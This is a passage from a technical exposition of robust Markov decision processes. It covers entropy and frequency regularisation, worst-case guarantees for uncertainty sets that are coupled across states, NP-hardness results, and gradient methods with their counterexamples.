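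If the −100 outcome becomes −1,000 and the good outcome rises to about 112, the average stays at 0.9. The regularised policy doesn't change, because its action probabilities depend only on the averages. But the worst 10 per cent of its outcomes now average about −474. Larger losses, offset in the same way, can make the gap as large as one likes.

The average return over the worst 10 per cent of outcomes equals the lowest expected return over all distributions that make no outcome more than ten times as likely as before. These distributions may also change the probabilities of the policy's own random choices, so they correspond to a stronger adversary than one who only alters transitions.

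The theorem shows that entropy can do harm, but not that it always does. If the gamble had an average of 1.1, the greedy policy would always take it, and its worst 10 per cent of outcomes would average −100. The regularised policy would take it about half the time, and its worst 10 per cent would average about −52. Neither policy accounts for the spread of outcomes, so which is safer depends on whether the risky action has the higher average.

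### The cost when nothing changes

A worst-case guarantee over a set of transition kernels that includes the nominal kernel cannot exceed the policy's nominal return. So if regularisation lowers that return far enough, no uncertainty set containing the nominal kernel can give a good guarantee. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows that this loss can be as large as the problem allows.

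In their small example, each action is a number between −1 and 1. At the start, a negative action leads to a good state and any other action leads to a bad one. In the good state, an action within 0.1 of zero earns a reward of 1 and any other action earns −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. The best policy goes to the good state and then picks an action near zero.

At temperature 1, the entropy term reverses this preference. To collect the reward in the good state, the policy must stay in an interval of width 0.2, where its entropy is at most $\log0.2\approx-1.61$. (The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative.) In the bad state it can spread over the full width of 2, which gives an entropy of $\log2\approx0.69$. The entropy difference of 2.30 exceeds the reward difference, which is 1.98 after discounting at 0.99, so the regularised policy goes to the bad state about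 58 per cent of the time. A KL penalty towards a uniform reference gives the same result.

The general theorem extends this to any problem with continuous actions. Its construction inserts a state before each original next state. In the inserted state, one interval of actions leads to the original next state and another ends the episode. Adjusting the interval widths and final rewards can give the inserted states any regularised values, and so produce any regularised policy at the preceding state. In the extreme case, the optimal regularised policy earns only what the worst policy earned in the original problem, while the best achievable return stays the same. This loss occurs at the exact optimum of the regularised objective, so more training or exploration would not remove it.

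## What does the guarantee say when changes are linked across states?

When changes are linked across states, an s-rectangular guarantee is still a valid lower bound on the return if the new transitions out of each state lie within the range allowed for that state. But the bound can be far too low, because it also covers combinations of changes that cannot occur together. The exact worst case over a set of linked changes is hard to compute, and the best policy for that set may need memory.

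### Why one change alters many states

Most changes in an environment have a single cause that affects many states at once. A more slippery floor makes a walking robot more likely to slip in every posture, and a software update can change what the same button does on every page of a website. In a stocking problem, tomorrow's stock is today's stock plus the order minus the demand, so a single demand distribution determines the transition probabilities at every stock level. If that distribution changes, all of these probabilities change together. An s-rectangular set instead lets the adversary choose them separately at each stock level. It can pair heavy demand at low stock with no demand at high stock, even though demand doesn't depend on the stock level.

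*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) gives a medical example. Genetic background and other shared factors influence how a patient moves between many states of health, so uncertainty about one factor makes many transitions uncertain.

Estimation from data also links the states, even if each state has separate causes. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, point out that, with enough data, the smallest confidence sets around an estimated kernel are ellipsoids. An ellipsoid limits a weighted sum of squared errors over the whole kernel, so a large error in one state leaves less room for errors elsewhere. This reflects the fact that many independent estimates are unlikely to be badly wrong at once.

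### The rectangular hull

Any coupled set has a rectangular hull, the smallest s-rectangular set that contains it. The hull consists of every kernel that takes its transitions at each state from some kernel in the coupled set, possibly a different one for each state. Because the hull contains the coupled set, a policy that earns at least some amount under every kernel in the hull also earns at least that amount under every kernel in the coupled set.

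A standard robust algorithm run on a coupled set solves the problem for the hull, even if the designer didn't intend that, because the robust Bellman operator treats each state separately and cannot account for links between states. The value-dependent regulariser has the same limitation, since Derman and colleagues compute it from a separate set of deviations for each state. Li and colleagues note that value iteration on a coupled set returns the optimal value for the hull, and that the resulting policy may be too cautious.

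The hull's value is lower than the true worst case by an amount that depends on the problem. Suppose a process passes through two states in turn. It collects a reward of 1 with probability $p$ in the first state and with probability $1-p$ in the second, where $p$ is the same unknown number between 0 and 1. The expected total is $p+(1-p)=1$ whatever $p$ is, so the true worst case is 1. In the hull, each state has its own $p$, so the adversary can set $p=0$ in the first and $p=1$ in the second. The process then collects no reward, so the hull's bound is 0.

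Suppose a process uses ten components, one after another, and each failure lowers the return by 1. At most one component can fail, so the true worst return is −1. In the hull, each component can fail regardless of the others, so the worst return is −10.

A bound that is too low can also lead to the wrong policy. Suppose the agent can avoid all ten components by taking a detour that reduces its reward by 2.

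| Policy | Return if nothing fails | Worst return if at most one fails | Worst return over the hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the components | 0 | −1 | −10 |
| Take the detour | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Robust training on the hull produces the detour policy. Its bound of −2 is exact, but the other policy does better both in normal operation and in the true worst case.

Statistical confidence ellipsoids also become much looser when they are replaced by their rectangular hulls. Suppose ten states each have one unknown probability, and we estimate the ten probabilities independently. With each error measured in standard errors, a 95 per cent confidence ball limits the sum of the squared errors to 18.3. Any single error can reach 4.28, but the ten errors together can add up to at most 13.5. The hull allows all ten to reach 4.28, for a total of 42.8. A designer who needs a rectangular set should build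 it directly, because ten separate intervals of 2.80 standard errors also contain all the true values with probability 95 per cent. Their total is 28.0, which is still about twice that of the ball.

Li and colleagues cite results for a machine-replacement problem, in which a machine wears out through eight operating states and the owner decides when to repair it. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem estimated the kernel from a recorded history and drew a coupled ellipsoid around the estimate. Under the true kernel, the best policy for the s-rectangular hull incurred costs up to 30 per cent higher than a policy computed approximately for the ellipsoid. For the sa-rectangular hull, which also removes the links between actions, the costs were up to 60 per cent higher. These figures measure how much excess caution adds to costs in ordinary operation.

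### Changes outside the hull

A rectangular set contains every combination of the changes allowed in each state, so it includes linked changes as long as the change in each state is small enough. If the new transitions out of even one state lie outside that state's range, the new kernel is outside the set and the theorem no longer applies.

In the three-state example from the first section, suppose the designer allows $p$ to lie anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9. Always taking action 1 then guarantees a return of at least 2.84. If a software update swaps the effects of the two actions, a nominal $p$ of 0.8 becomes 0.2 and the return falls to 0.95. If $p$ fell to 0, the return would be 0, the lowest possible with these rewards. The guarantee does not limit the loss in either case, because both values of $p$ are outside the designer's range.

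A designer who knows how far the new kernel can lie from the set can still get a weaker bound by subtracting the largest loss that a shift of that size can cause, as in the previous section. Without a limit on that distance, only the trivial bound remains, which assumes the lowest reward at every step.

When changes in different states share a cause, this affects both how often the guarantee fails and how badly. Suppose there are 100 states, and the transitions in each have a 99 per cent chance of staying within their range. If the states change independently, the chance that all of them stay within range is about 37 per cent. If a single cause moves them all in or out of range together, that chance is 99 per cent, but in the other 1 per cent of cases the transitions are out of range in every state.

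### The Bellman recursion fails

Grand-Clément proves that the robust Bellman equation cannot, in general, give the exact worst case for a coupled set. If a closed, convex set is not s-rectangular, the equation gives the wrong optimal value for some choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor.

The proof starts from a kernel $K$ that is in the hull but not in the set. Because the set is convex, a hyperplane separates it from $K$, so there are numbers $U(s,a,s')$ whose sum, weighted by the transition probabilities, is lower under $K$ than under any kernel in the set. Grand-Clément uses these numbers as rewards, sets the discount factor to 0, and chooses the starting state and the action uniformly at random. The worst expected reward over the hull is then lower than the worst over the set. Adding a constant to each action's reward then makes the uniform policy optimal over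 the hull. The recursion returns the hull's value for this policy, which is less than the policy guarantees over the set.

These rewards depend on the next state as well as the current state and action. If rewards don't depend on the next state, the recursion remains exact for some special coupled sets.

### The best action can depend on how the process starts

An ordinary Markov decision process always has a single policy that is optimal for every starting distribution. This can fail when changes are coupled across states, as a simplified version of an example by Grand-Clément shows. There are two states, A and B, and the agent makes one decision. State A gives an average reward of $1-p$. In state B, the agent can choose a safe action with a reward of 0 or a gamble with an average reward of $2p-1$. The value of $p$ is unknown, lies between 0 and 1, and is the same in both states.

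An agent that is certain to start in B should never gamble, since $p$ might be 0 and the gamble would then lose 1. The safe action guarantees 0. But suppose the agent starts in A or B with equal probability. If it gambles half the time in B, its expected reward is

$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(2p-1)=\tfrac14$$

for every $p$. If it never gambles, its expected reward is $\tfrac12(1-p)$, which falls to 0 at $p=1$. The gamble is worth taking because it pays well for exactly those values of $p$ at which state A pays badly.

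The best plan therefore changes once the agent knows where it is. Before the start, it should plan, when in B, to gamble half the time. Once it is in B, it would recalculate the worst case and stop gambling, because the rewards in A no longer offset the risk. Li and colleagues call this a failure of time consistency and say it is why dynamic programming, which plans from each state onwards, does not work for coupled sets.

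Grand-Clément also proves a converse for problems with at least two states, at least two actions and a closed, convex uncertainty set. If a policy that is optimal from every starting distribution exists for all rewards and discount factors, the set must be s-rectangular. A policy that remembers its starting state can be optimal from each known start, but the example shows that this does not extend to random starts.

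### Why evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard

When changes are linked across states, it is hard even to find the worst case for a given policy. Grand-Clément proves this with an argument adapted from Goh and colleagues. It uses the Hamiltonian-cycle problem, which is to decide whether a network of one-way links contains a closed route that visits every point exactly once. This problem is NP-complete, so an efficient method for it would give efficient methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known.

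Each of the $n$ points of the network becomes a state with only one action, so there is only one policy. The process starts in state $s_0$, which gives a reward of 1 at every visit, and all other states give 0. The adversary may choose any transition probabilities that use only the network's links, provided that the probabilities of entering each state, summed over all the states the process could come from, equal 1. This condition couples the states, because raising the probability of entering a state from one place means lowering it from another.

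To keep the return low, the adversary must delay each return to $s_0$ for as long as possible. The condition on entries implies that, in the long run, the process spends equal time in every state that it can reach from $s_0$. There are at most $n$ of these, so the average time $T$ between visits to $s_0$ is at most $n$ steps. The discounted return is $1/(1-\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T])$, where $T$ now stands for the random time itself. Because $\gamma^T$ is a convex function of $T$, its average is at least $\gamma^n$, and so

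$$R\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma^n}.$$

If the network has a Hamiltonian cycle, the adversary can send the process around it. The process then comes back to $s_0$ every $n$ steps exactly, and the return equals the bound.

For the other direction, suppose that some permitted kernel attains the bound. Every return to $s_0$ must then take exactly $n$ steps, since any variation would raise the average of $\gamma^T$. The kernel's rows and columns all sum to 1, so by Birkhoff's theorem it is a weighted average of permutation matrices, each of which sends no two states to the same state. Starting from $s_0$, any one of these permutations must take $n$ steps to come back, because otherwise the process would have some chance of returning early. The permutation therefore visits every state once, which makes it a Hamiltonian cycle. Deciding whether the worst return is as low as $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ therefore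 decides whether the network has such a cycle.

The hull of this set is easy to handle, but its worst-case return can be well below the true one. With ten states, links between every pair and a discount factor of 0.9, the true worst return is 1.54. In the hull, the condition on entries no longer constrains the states jointly, so the adversary can trap the process in a loop that avoids $s_0$. The worst return is then 1, the reward for the first visit.

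The result also implies that, unless P = NP, no efficiently computable penalty can turn the nominal return into the exact worst case for every coupled set of this kind. Such a penalty could be used to solve the Hamiltonian-cycle problem efficiently. However, the hardness applies to large sets with many interlocking conditions, whereas the adversary has only one number to choose if a single friction coefficient determines the whole kernel.

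### Policies that learn from what happens

With a coupled set, a policy can also do better by remembering the past. If the kernel is fixed, what the agent sees in one state is evidence about what will happen in others, and a stationary policy cannot use this evidence.

Memory can help even without coupling if the set is not convex. In the three-state example with $p$ fixed at either 0 or 1, Grand-Clément's policy with memory guarantees 4.29, while the best stationary policy guarantees 2.37. The policy with memory tosses a coin only in the first round, which is worth $0.9\times0.5=0.45$. After that it reaches the good state every time, which adds 3.84. An agent who knew $p$ from the beginning would earn only 0.45 more. The two-point set is s-rectangular, because only the start state is uncertain, but it is not convex. A convex set containing both points would also include $p=1/2$, where nothing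 the agent learns is useful.

In a coupled set, memory can help even if the set is convex. Suppose a light turns red with probability $p$ and blue otherwise, and then goes out. The agent then chooses one of two routes, each with two attempts at a prize of 1. Each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ on the first route and $1-p$ on the second. The same $p$, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1, applies to the light and all the attempts.

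An agent without a memory can guarantee at most 0.5. The first route always fails at $p=0$ and the second always fails at $p=1$, so the agent can do no better than toss a coin. An agent that remembers the light can take the first route after red and the second after blue. Its chance of winning is

$$p\,\bigl(1-(1-p)^2\bigr)+(1-p)\bigl(1-p^2\bigr)=1-p+p^2,$$

which is never below 0.75. No policy guarantees more, because at $p=1/2$ both routes win with probability 0.75. In the hull, every attempt has its own probability, the light provides no information, and the guarantee is 0 for both agents.

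Wang and Si prove a general result for learning agents judged by long-run average reward instead of a discounted total. The kernel stays fixed, and the set can have any shape. A policy's regret is the gap between the total reward it collects and what it would have collected at the best long-run average for the true kernel. If regret grows more slowly than time under every kernel in the set, the average loss per step shrinks to zero. The policy then does as well in the long run as if it had known the kernel, and no policy can guarantee more. Ordinary learning algorithms can therefore be optimal in the worst case without rectangularity. In the three-state example with $p$ equal to 0 or 1, a learning agent averages 0.5 per step, while the coin-tosser averages 0.25.

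The result needs some assumption about recovering from mistakes. Wang and Si assume, roughly, that the agent can always get back to the states that matter under every kernel in the set. They also construct a problem where no such assumption holds and the regret of every policy grows in proportion to time.

A long-run average also ignores any temporary loss, however large, so a policy can be optimal by this standard and still do arbitrarily badly at first. To limit early losses, Wang and Si design a policy that starts with the best actions for the worst kernel in the set and keeps testing whether the observed transitions are consistent with that kernel. If they are not, the policy switches to a learning algorithm. At any time, the policy's expected total reward is at most a constant below the guaranteed average multiplied by the number of steps so far.

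### Kernels that change over time

The hull is too pessimistic only if the link between states persists while the process runs. If the adversary can instead choose a new kernel from the coupled set at every step, after seeing the current state, only the transitions out of that state matter at that step. Grand-Clément proves that in that case the worst case for a stationary policy is exactly its robust value over the hull.

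In the example with ten components, the worst return depends on what "at most one can fail" means. If at most one component fails during the whole run, the worst return is −1. If at most one is broken at any moment but the fault can move, the fault may always be in the component that the process is about to use, so all ten fail in turn and the return is −10. Similarly, if $p$ can change between the two states that give a reward with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the worst total is 0.

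The adversary can gain from changing the kernel even if it must choose before seeing the current state. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, a process with two states earns 1 whenever it stays in the same state. One kernel sends the process to the first state from anywhere, another sends it to the second, and the set contains all mixtures of the two. With a discount factor of 0.9, the lowest return under a fixed mixture is about 4.99. If the adversary alternates between the two kernels instead, the process moves at every step and the return is 0.

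Changing kernels also affect how useful memory is. If the adversary sees the current state before it chooses, past transitions give no information about future ones, and some stationary policy is optimal. If it must choose before seeing the state, the best policy may have to vary over time, although the gain over a stationary policy can be small. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a policy that changes its action probabilities after the first step guarantees 0.3125, while the best stationary policy guarantees 0.3.

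A designer using the less pessimistic bound must therefore know how quickly the environment can change compared with the length of a run. A robot that walks on one floor throughout a run faces a fixed kernel, even if the floor changes between runs. If it crosses from carpet to tile to wet concrete in a single run, and the state doesn't record the surface, a bound that assumes one friction coefficient throughout doesn't apply, but the hull's bound still applies as long as each surface is in the set.

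## Can regularisation cover changes that are linked across states?

Regularisation can cover reward changes that are linked across states, as long as the transition kernel is known. The penalty then depends on how often the policy visits each state, unlike a penalty on action probabilities. Linked changes in transitions are harder to cover because only a few special sets of kernels have exact formulas or recursions. For the rest, an algorithm has to search for the worst kernel and can miss it. A counterexample from 2026 also undermines the proof that some of these algorithms find the best policy.

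### Regularising how often the policy visits each state

Let the true rewards be the nominal rewards $r_0$ plus an error $\rho$ from a set $\mathcal{R}$, which may link all states and actions. Under a fixed kernel, the return is a sum of rewards weighted by the occupancy measure $\mu$, so the worst return is

$$\min_{\rho\in\mathcal{R}}\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\bigl(r_0(s,a)+\rho(s,a)\bigr)=\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)r_0(s,a)-\sigma_{\mathcal{R}}(-\mu).$$

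This extends Derman and colleagues' rule for reward errors in one state by replacing that state's action probabilities with the whole occupancy measure $\mu$. It does not require rectangularity. If the squared errors over all states and actions sum to at most $\alpha^2$, the penalty is $\alpha\|\mu\|$. Gadot, Derman and colleagues introduced such penalties in 2024 and called them frequency regularisation. Wang and Si note that policy-gradient training converges with them.

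Suppose an agent chooses between two corridors of ten states each. Each state gives a reward of 1 in the first corridor and 0.9 in the second, so the totals are 10 and 9. The squared errors in the twenty rewards sum to at most 0.4. If the agent takes the first corridor with probability $x$, the penalty is $2\sqrt{x^2+(1-x)^2}$, as in the earlier example with action values 10 and 9. The best $x$ is again 0.689, which guarantees a total reward of 8.18. The rectangular hull would let all ten rewards in a corridor fall by 0.632 at once. The best guarantee would be only 3.68, and the agent would get it by always taking the first corridor.

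The regularised objective is concave in the occupancy measure, and the possible occupancy measures form a convex set, so a designer who can list the states can use standard convex optimisation. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that gradient steps on the policy itself also reach the optimum if the process has some chance of starting in each state.

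Memory does not improve the optimal worst-case guarantee when the set of possible reward functions is closed and convex. By the minimax theorem, the set contains a reward function under which no policy, with or without memory, earns more than that guarantee. The best policy can still depend on the starting distribution, as in the gamble example, where only the rewards were linked.

All this requires a known kernel. Kitamura and colleagues prove that the problem becomes NP-hard when the designer combines a finite list of reward functions with a set of transitions, even an sa-rectangular one. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, finding a policy within 0.36 of the best robust value is NP-hard.

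### State entropy and an adversary who sees the visits

State entropy is another penalty on visits, and Ashlag and colleagues work out the reward changes that match it exactly. With $d(s)$ again the discounted share of visits to state $s$, let $\Delta(s)$ be the amount by which the adversary lowers the average reward of the policy's actions there. Their Theorem 3.1 limits the adversary to

$$\tau\log\Bigl(\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_s e^{\Delta(s)/\tau}\Bigr)\le\epsilon.$$

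The worst average reward per step is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}[r]-\tau\bigl(\log|S|-H(d)\bigr)-\epsilon.$$

The bracketed term is the KL divergence of $d$ from the uniform distribution over states. The direct proof for KL-regularised policies therefore applies here, with states in place of actions. The worst change is $\Delta(s)=\tau\log(|S|\,d(s))+\epsilon$. The printed formula omits the factor $|S|$.

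This worst change depends on how often the policy visits each state across the whole process, unlike the worst change for policy entropy. Suppose a policy spends half its time in one of 100 states and divides the rest equally among the others. At temperature 0.1 and $\epsilon=0$, the adversary lowers the reward in that state by 0.39 and raises it by 0.07 in each of the others, so the policy's average reward falls by 0.16 per step.

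Because $\Delta(s)$ is an average over the policy's actions, this set of rewards changes with the policy. A fixed set that instead applies the limit to the largest reduction among the actions in each state gives the same guarantee. The adversary can still do as much damage, because it can lower all the rewards in a state by the same amount.

A higher temperature lets the adversary distribute its changes more unevenly across states. Ashlag and colleagues prove that the set of allowed changes grows with the temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, the set approaches a rectangular set in which no state's average reward falls by more than $\epsilon$. As the temperature grows without limit, only the average reduction over all states must be at most $\epsilon$. The table shows how far the reward in one of 100 states can fall when $\epsilon=0.01$ and the other rewards are unchanged.

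| Temperature | Largest fall in one state's reward |
|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.95 |
| Without limit | 1.00 |

The adversary can lower one reward further by raising others. The penalty is proportional to the temperature, so at very high temperatures only a policy that visits all states almost equally has a useful guarantee.

State entropy is also hard to measure. In a continuous state space with $D$ dimensions, the error of the usual nearest-neighbour estimate shrinks like $n^{-1/D}$ with the number $n$ of trajectories, while the error for the return or the policy entropy shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. In six dimensions, halving the error therefore takes 64 times as many trajectories for state entropy, but four times as many for the other two. Ashlag and colleagues also describe a small grid in which an agent maximises the entropy estimated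 from a single trajectory. The best policy there always follows the longest route to the goal, so it visits many states but has no alternative if something blocks the route.

### Transitions built from shared factors

For transitions, the easiest coupled sets are those in which one kernel is the worst for every state and action at once. An r-rectangular set has this property. It writes every kernel as a mixture of $m$ shared distributions over next states,

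$$P(s'|s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^m u_i(s,a)\,w_i(s'),$$

with known weights $u_i(s,a)$ that are non-negative and sum to 1. The adversary chooses each factor $w_i$ from its own set. A factor might describe the condition of a machine after a day of heavy use, whichever state and action led to that day. Changing one factor changes the transitions from every state and action that give it positive weight.

For a given value function $v$, the adversary minimises every $\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)v(s')$. Since the weights on the factors $w_i$ are non-negative, it can do this by minimising each $\sum_{s'}w_i(s')v(s')$ separately, so the same factors are worst for every state and action. Grand-Clément concludes that a compact r-rectangular set has the same robust value as its sa-rectangular hull. Standard robust value iteration is therefore exact, and some deterministic policy is optimal.

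This requires rewards that do not depend on the next state. Otherwise, evaluating a policy can be NP-hard even with one factor. Grand-Clément's proof uses a network whose points are the states. Moving between linked points gives a reward of 0, and any other move gives 1. The adversary chooses a single distribution for the next point, which applies at every current point. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, the lowest average reward is 1 divided by the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to one another. Finding the size of that group is NP-hard.

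The construction also excludes many natural links. In the earlier example, one unknown $p$ raised the chance of a reward in one state and lowered it in another. No r-rectangular set can represent that link, because the true worst case differed from the worst case over the hull. Wang and Si add that the shared factors in medical problems often depend on one another or affect transitions non-linearly, which r-rectangularity doesn't allow.

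### Limiting the number of deviations

Mannor, Mebel and Xu proposed a different restriction in 2012, in a paper titled *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*. Transitions normally follow the nominal kernel $P_0$, but the adversary may deviate from it at most $k$ times during a run. In the version that Grand-Clément describes, both sides know how many deviations remain. Adding that number to the state gives an exact recursion:

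$$V_k(s)=\max_a\Bigl[r(s,a)+\gamma\min\Bigl\{\sum_{s'}P_0(s'|s,a)V_k(s'),\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V_{k-1}(s')\Bigr\}\Bigr].$$

At each step, the adversary either leaves the transitions unchanged or uses one of its remaining deviations. When none remain, the equation is the ordinary Bellman equation. This requires $k+1$ copies of the state space, one for each possible number of deviations left.

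In the example with ten components, $k=1$ gives the true worst return, and the detour becomes the better choice at $k=3$.

However, the agent has to notice each deviation. A broken component may be obvious, but Grand-Clément points out that the agent usually cannot tell from a single observed transition which probabilities produced it. The limit also applies to the total number of deviations over time, so a permanent fault in one state counts as another deviation at every visit.

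### One error budget for the whole kernel

A confidence set built from data usually puts a single limit on the errors across the whole kernel. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) studies such a set, a ball in which the errors for each state and action sum to zero and the $p$-norm of all the errors together is at most $\beta$.

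They split the ball into infinitely many sa-rectangular sets. Each one gives state $s$ and action $a$ its own radius $b(s,a)$, and the $p$-norm of all the radii is at most $\beta$. In every such set, the worst kernel shifts probability in a single pattern $k$ over next states, scaled by $b(s,a)$. The entries of $k$ sum to zero and its $p$-norm is at most 1. The Sherman–Morrison formula from linear algebra gives the exact return after such a change, so

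$$\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}R(\pi,P)=R(\pi,P_0)-\gamma\max_{b,k}\frac{\langle k,v\rangle\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)b(s,a)}{1+\gamma\langle k,v_b\rangle}.$$

Here $v$ and $\mu$ are the value function and occupancy measure under the nominal kernel, $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the sum of products over states, and $v_b$ is the policy's value function with $b$ as the reward.

The denominator is close to 1 when $\beta$ is small. The maxima over $b$ and $k$ then separate, and the penalty is approximately

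$$\gamma\,\beta\,\kappa_q(v)\,\|\mu\|_q,$$

with $1/p+1/q=1$ and $\kappa_q(v)$ the spread of the values, as for s-rectangular balls. So the regulariser for coupled transitions is roughly the frequency regulariser for coupled rewards, multiplied by the spread of the values.

For example, suppose a process starts in one of ten states with equal probability, then moves to an end state worth 20 or one worth 0, also with equal probability. No other transitions are possible. With a discount factor of 0.8, the nominal return is 8.00. If each starting state has its own $L_2$ radius of 0.177, the worst return is 6.00. If all ten states share one budget of 0.177, the penalty is 0.63 and the worst return is 7.37. The formula is exact here because the process makes only one uncertain transition.

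Maximising over $b$ and $k$ is difficult in general. Kumar and colleagues argue that the standard hardness proof does not apply to these balls, because it needs a set with many separate linear constraints. Their argument does not provide an efficient algorithm, but Wang and Si report that this line of work has produced a polynomial-time method for $p=1$. The formula also assumes that $\beta$ is small enough to keep all probabilities non-negative.

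### Searching for the worst kernel

For other convex sets, Li and colleagues search for the worst kernel directly. They describe the kernels in the set by $q$ parameters and use projected Langevin dynamics. Each step changes the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the policy's return fastest, adds random noise, and moves the result back into the set if it has left. The noise lets the search escape local minima.

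With suitable settings, the expected return under the final kernel is within $\epsilon$ of the true worst case. But the number of steps the theorem requires grows exponentially with a power of $q$, and faster than $1/\epsilon^4$ as $\epsilon$ shrinks. In a test on a 25-cell grid with a coupled ellipsoid, the kernel had 2,400 parameters. The search ran for 100 steps, too few for the theorem's guarantee to apply, and took five to seven minutes for one policy.

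Such a search may find a kernel whose return is higher than the robust value, so that return does not guarantee worst-case performance. Tests in altered simulators have the same limitation.

Li and colleagues also give a faster, approximate method. At each step, it replaces the return with its linear approximation around the current kernel $P'$, finds the kernel in the set that minimises this approximation, and moves $P'$ part of the way towards that kernel. For rewards between 0 and 1, it stops within $8\gamma^2/(\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^5)$ steps, which is about 65 million when $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.1$.

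The method can stop at a local minimum, and the possible error depends on how far the set is from being rectangular. Li and colleagues measure this by

$$\delta(P')=\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\langle\nabla R(\pi,P'),P\rangle-\min_{P\in\mathrm{hull}(\mathcal{U})}\langle\nabla R(\pi,P'),P\rangle,$$

where $\nabla R$ is the gradient of the return with respect to the kernel. The measure is the extra harm, in the linear approximation, that the adversary could do by choosing transitions separately in each state. It is zero for an s-rectangular set. In the two-state example with rewards at probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, it is 1, the whole gap between the true worst case and the hull's.

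Let $\delta$ be the largest value of this measure over the set. The return under the kernel found is then at most $C(2\epsilon+\delta)$ above the robust value, where $C$ is the largest ratio between the visits to any state under two kernels in the hull. Li and colleagues assume that the process can reach every state from every other under all kernels in the hull, which keeps $C$ finite.

This error bound gives no better guarantee than the hull does. The proof compares the kernel found by the search with the worst case over the hull, so subtracting the error from the return under that kernel gives at most the hull's robust value, which dynamic programming finds exactly. The two calculations are more useful together, because the true robust value lies between the hull's robust value and the return under any kernel the search finds.

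Li and colleagues improve the policy by alternating between a "critic", which finds a nearly worst kernel for the current policy, and an "actor", which takes a gradient step to improve the policy under that kernel. Their Theorem 4.5 states that the average gap to the best robust value falls below $\epsilon$ after on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ rounds, so halving the gap takes 16 times as many rounds. This count excludes the critic's computation, which may be exponential in each round.

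### When gradient steps lead to the wrong policy

The theorem relies on gradient dominance, which means that a policy's distance from the optimum is at most a constant times the improvement the gradient predicts. A policy that no small change improves must therefore be optimal. Ordinary Markov decision processes have this property if every state has a positive starting probability. Kitamura and colleagues show that robust problems can lack it, even with only two possible kernels.

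Their example has two ordinary states, 1 and 2, and a bad state that gives a reward of −1 whenever the process leaves it. Under the first kernel, action 1 leads to state 1 from either ordinary state. Action 2 leads from state 1 to the bad state, but from state 2 it leads back to state 2. The bad state leads to state 2. The second kernel swaps the roles of states 1 and 2. The discount factor is 0.9, and the process starts in each ordinary state with probability 0.45 and in the bad state with probability 0.1. The table gives the robust value of policies that use the same action probabilities in both ordinary states.

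| Probability of action 1 | Robust value |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.505 |
| 0.1 | −1.11 |
| 0.5 | −1.94 |
| 0.9 | −0.81 |
| 1 | −0.10 |

Always taking action 1 is best, since the process then never returns to the bad state. But a policy that always takes action 2 cannot reach this one through small improvements. Taking action 1 occasionally in state 1 helps slightly under the first kernel, because it delays the bad state. Under the second kernel, it moves the process out of a safe state and into one from which action 2 leads to the bad state. Worst-case performance depends only on the kernel under which the change does harm, so it falls. Kitamura and colleagues prove that gradient training that starts from always taking action 2 stays close to that policy forever if the steps are small enough.

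One earlier proof contains a mistake about policies with several worst kernels. Each kernel has its own gradient, and the proof relies on the inference that if an average of these gradients is zero, at least one of them must be zero. That inference is invalid because gradients that each point to an improvement can still average to zero, just as −1 and 1 do. Li and colleagues' proof relies on the same inference, so their $1/\epsilon^4$ result no longer has a valid proof.

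The example does not show what happens in convex sets, which Li and colleagues' critic requires. If the adversary can also mix the two kernels, an equal mixture is the worst case for a policy that always takes action 2. Under that mixture, taking action 1 more often helps in both states, so the policy is no longer a trap.

For a finite list of kernels, a policy is easy to evaluate by trying each kernel in turn. But at a discount factor of 0.9, where returns range only from 0 to 10, finding a policy whose robust value is within about 3.6 of the best is NP-hard, so better algorithms cannot remove the difficulty entirely.

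Kitamura and colleagues also prove that gradient dominance holds under either of two conditions. One is that each policy has a single worst kernel, which covers problems where only the rewards are uncertain. The other is that, among a policy's worst models, one gives the lowest value to every action in every state, which covers sa-rectangular and r-rectangular sets. Whether gradient dominance holds for s-rectangular sets in general remains open, though dynamic programming can solve those problems. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda, 2026) instead assumes separate smoothness conditions for the policy and the adversary, and limits how much the transitions may differ between the adversary's updates.

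### Penalising the adversary's choice of kernel

A penalty on the adversary can make the worst kernel unique even in a coupled set. Kitamura and colleagues suggest a squared-distance penalty, which for rewards gives the training objective

$$\max_\pi\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\Bigl[R(\pi,P)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|P-P_0\|^2\Bigr].$$

If $\mathcal{U}$ is convex and $\lambda$ is large enough to outweigh the curvature of the return, the bracket is strongly convex in $P$, so there is a single worst kernel, which a convex solver can find. Subtracting $\lambda\beta^2/2$ from the minimum gives a lower bound on the policy's return under every kernel in $\mathcal{U}$ within distance $\beta$ of the nominal one. Because the amount subtracted grows with $\beta^2$, a large $\lambda$ works best for small changes.

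### Long-run averages

Gradient methods also exist for coupled problems where the objective is long-run average reward. Veeravalli and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which the method again needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ rounds and an oracle that supplies the worst kernel. Wang and Si describe work by Satheesh and colleagues that converts average-reward problems into discounted ones with an entropy term. The entropy term makes the problem easier for gradient methods, but the uncertainty set provides the protection.

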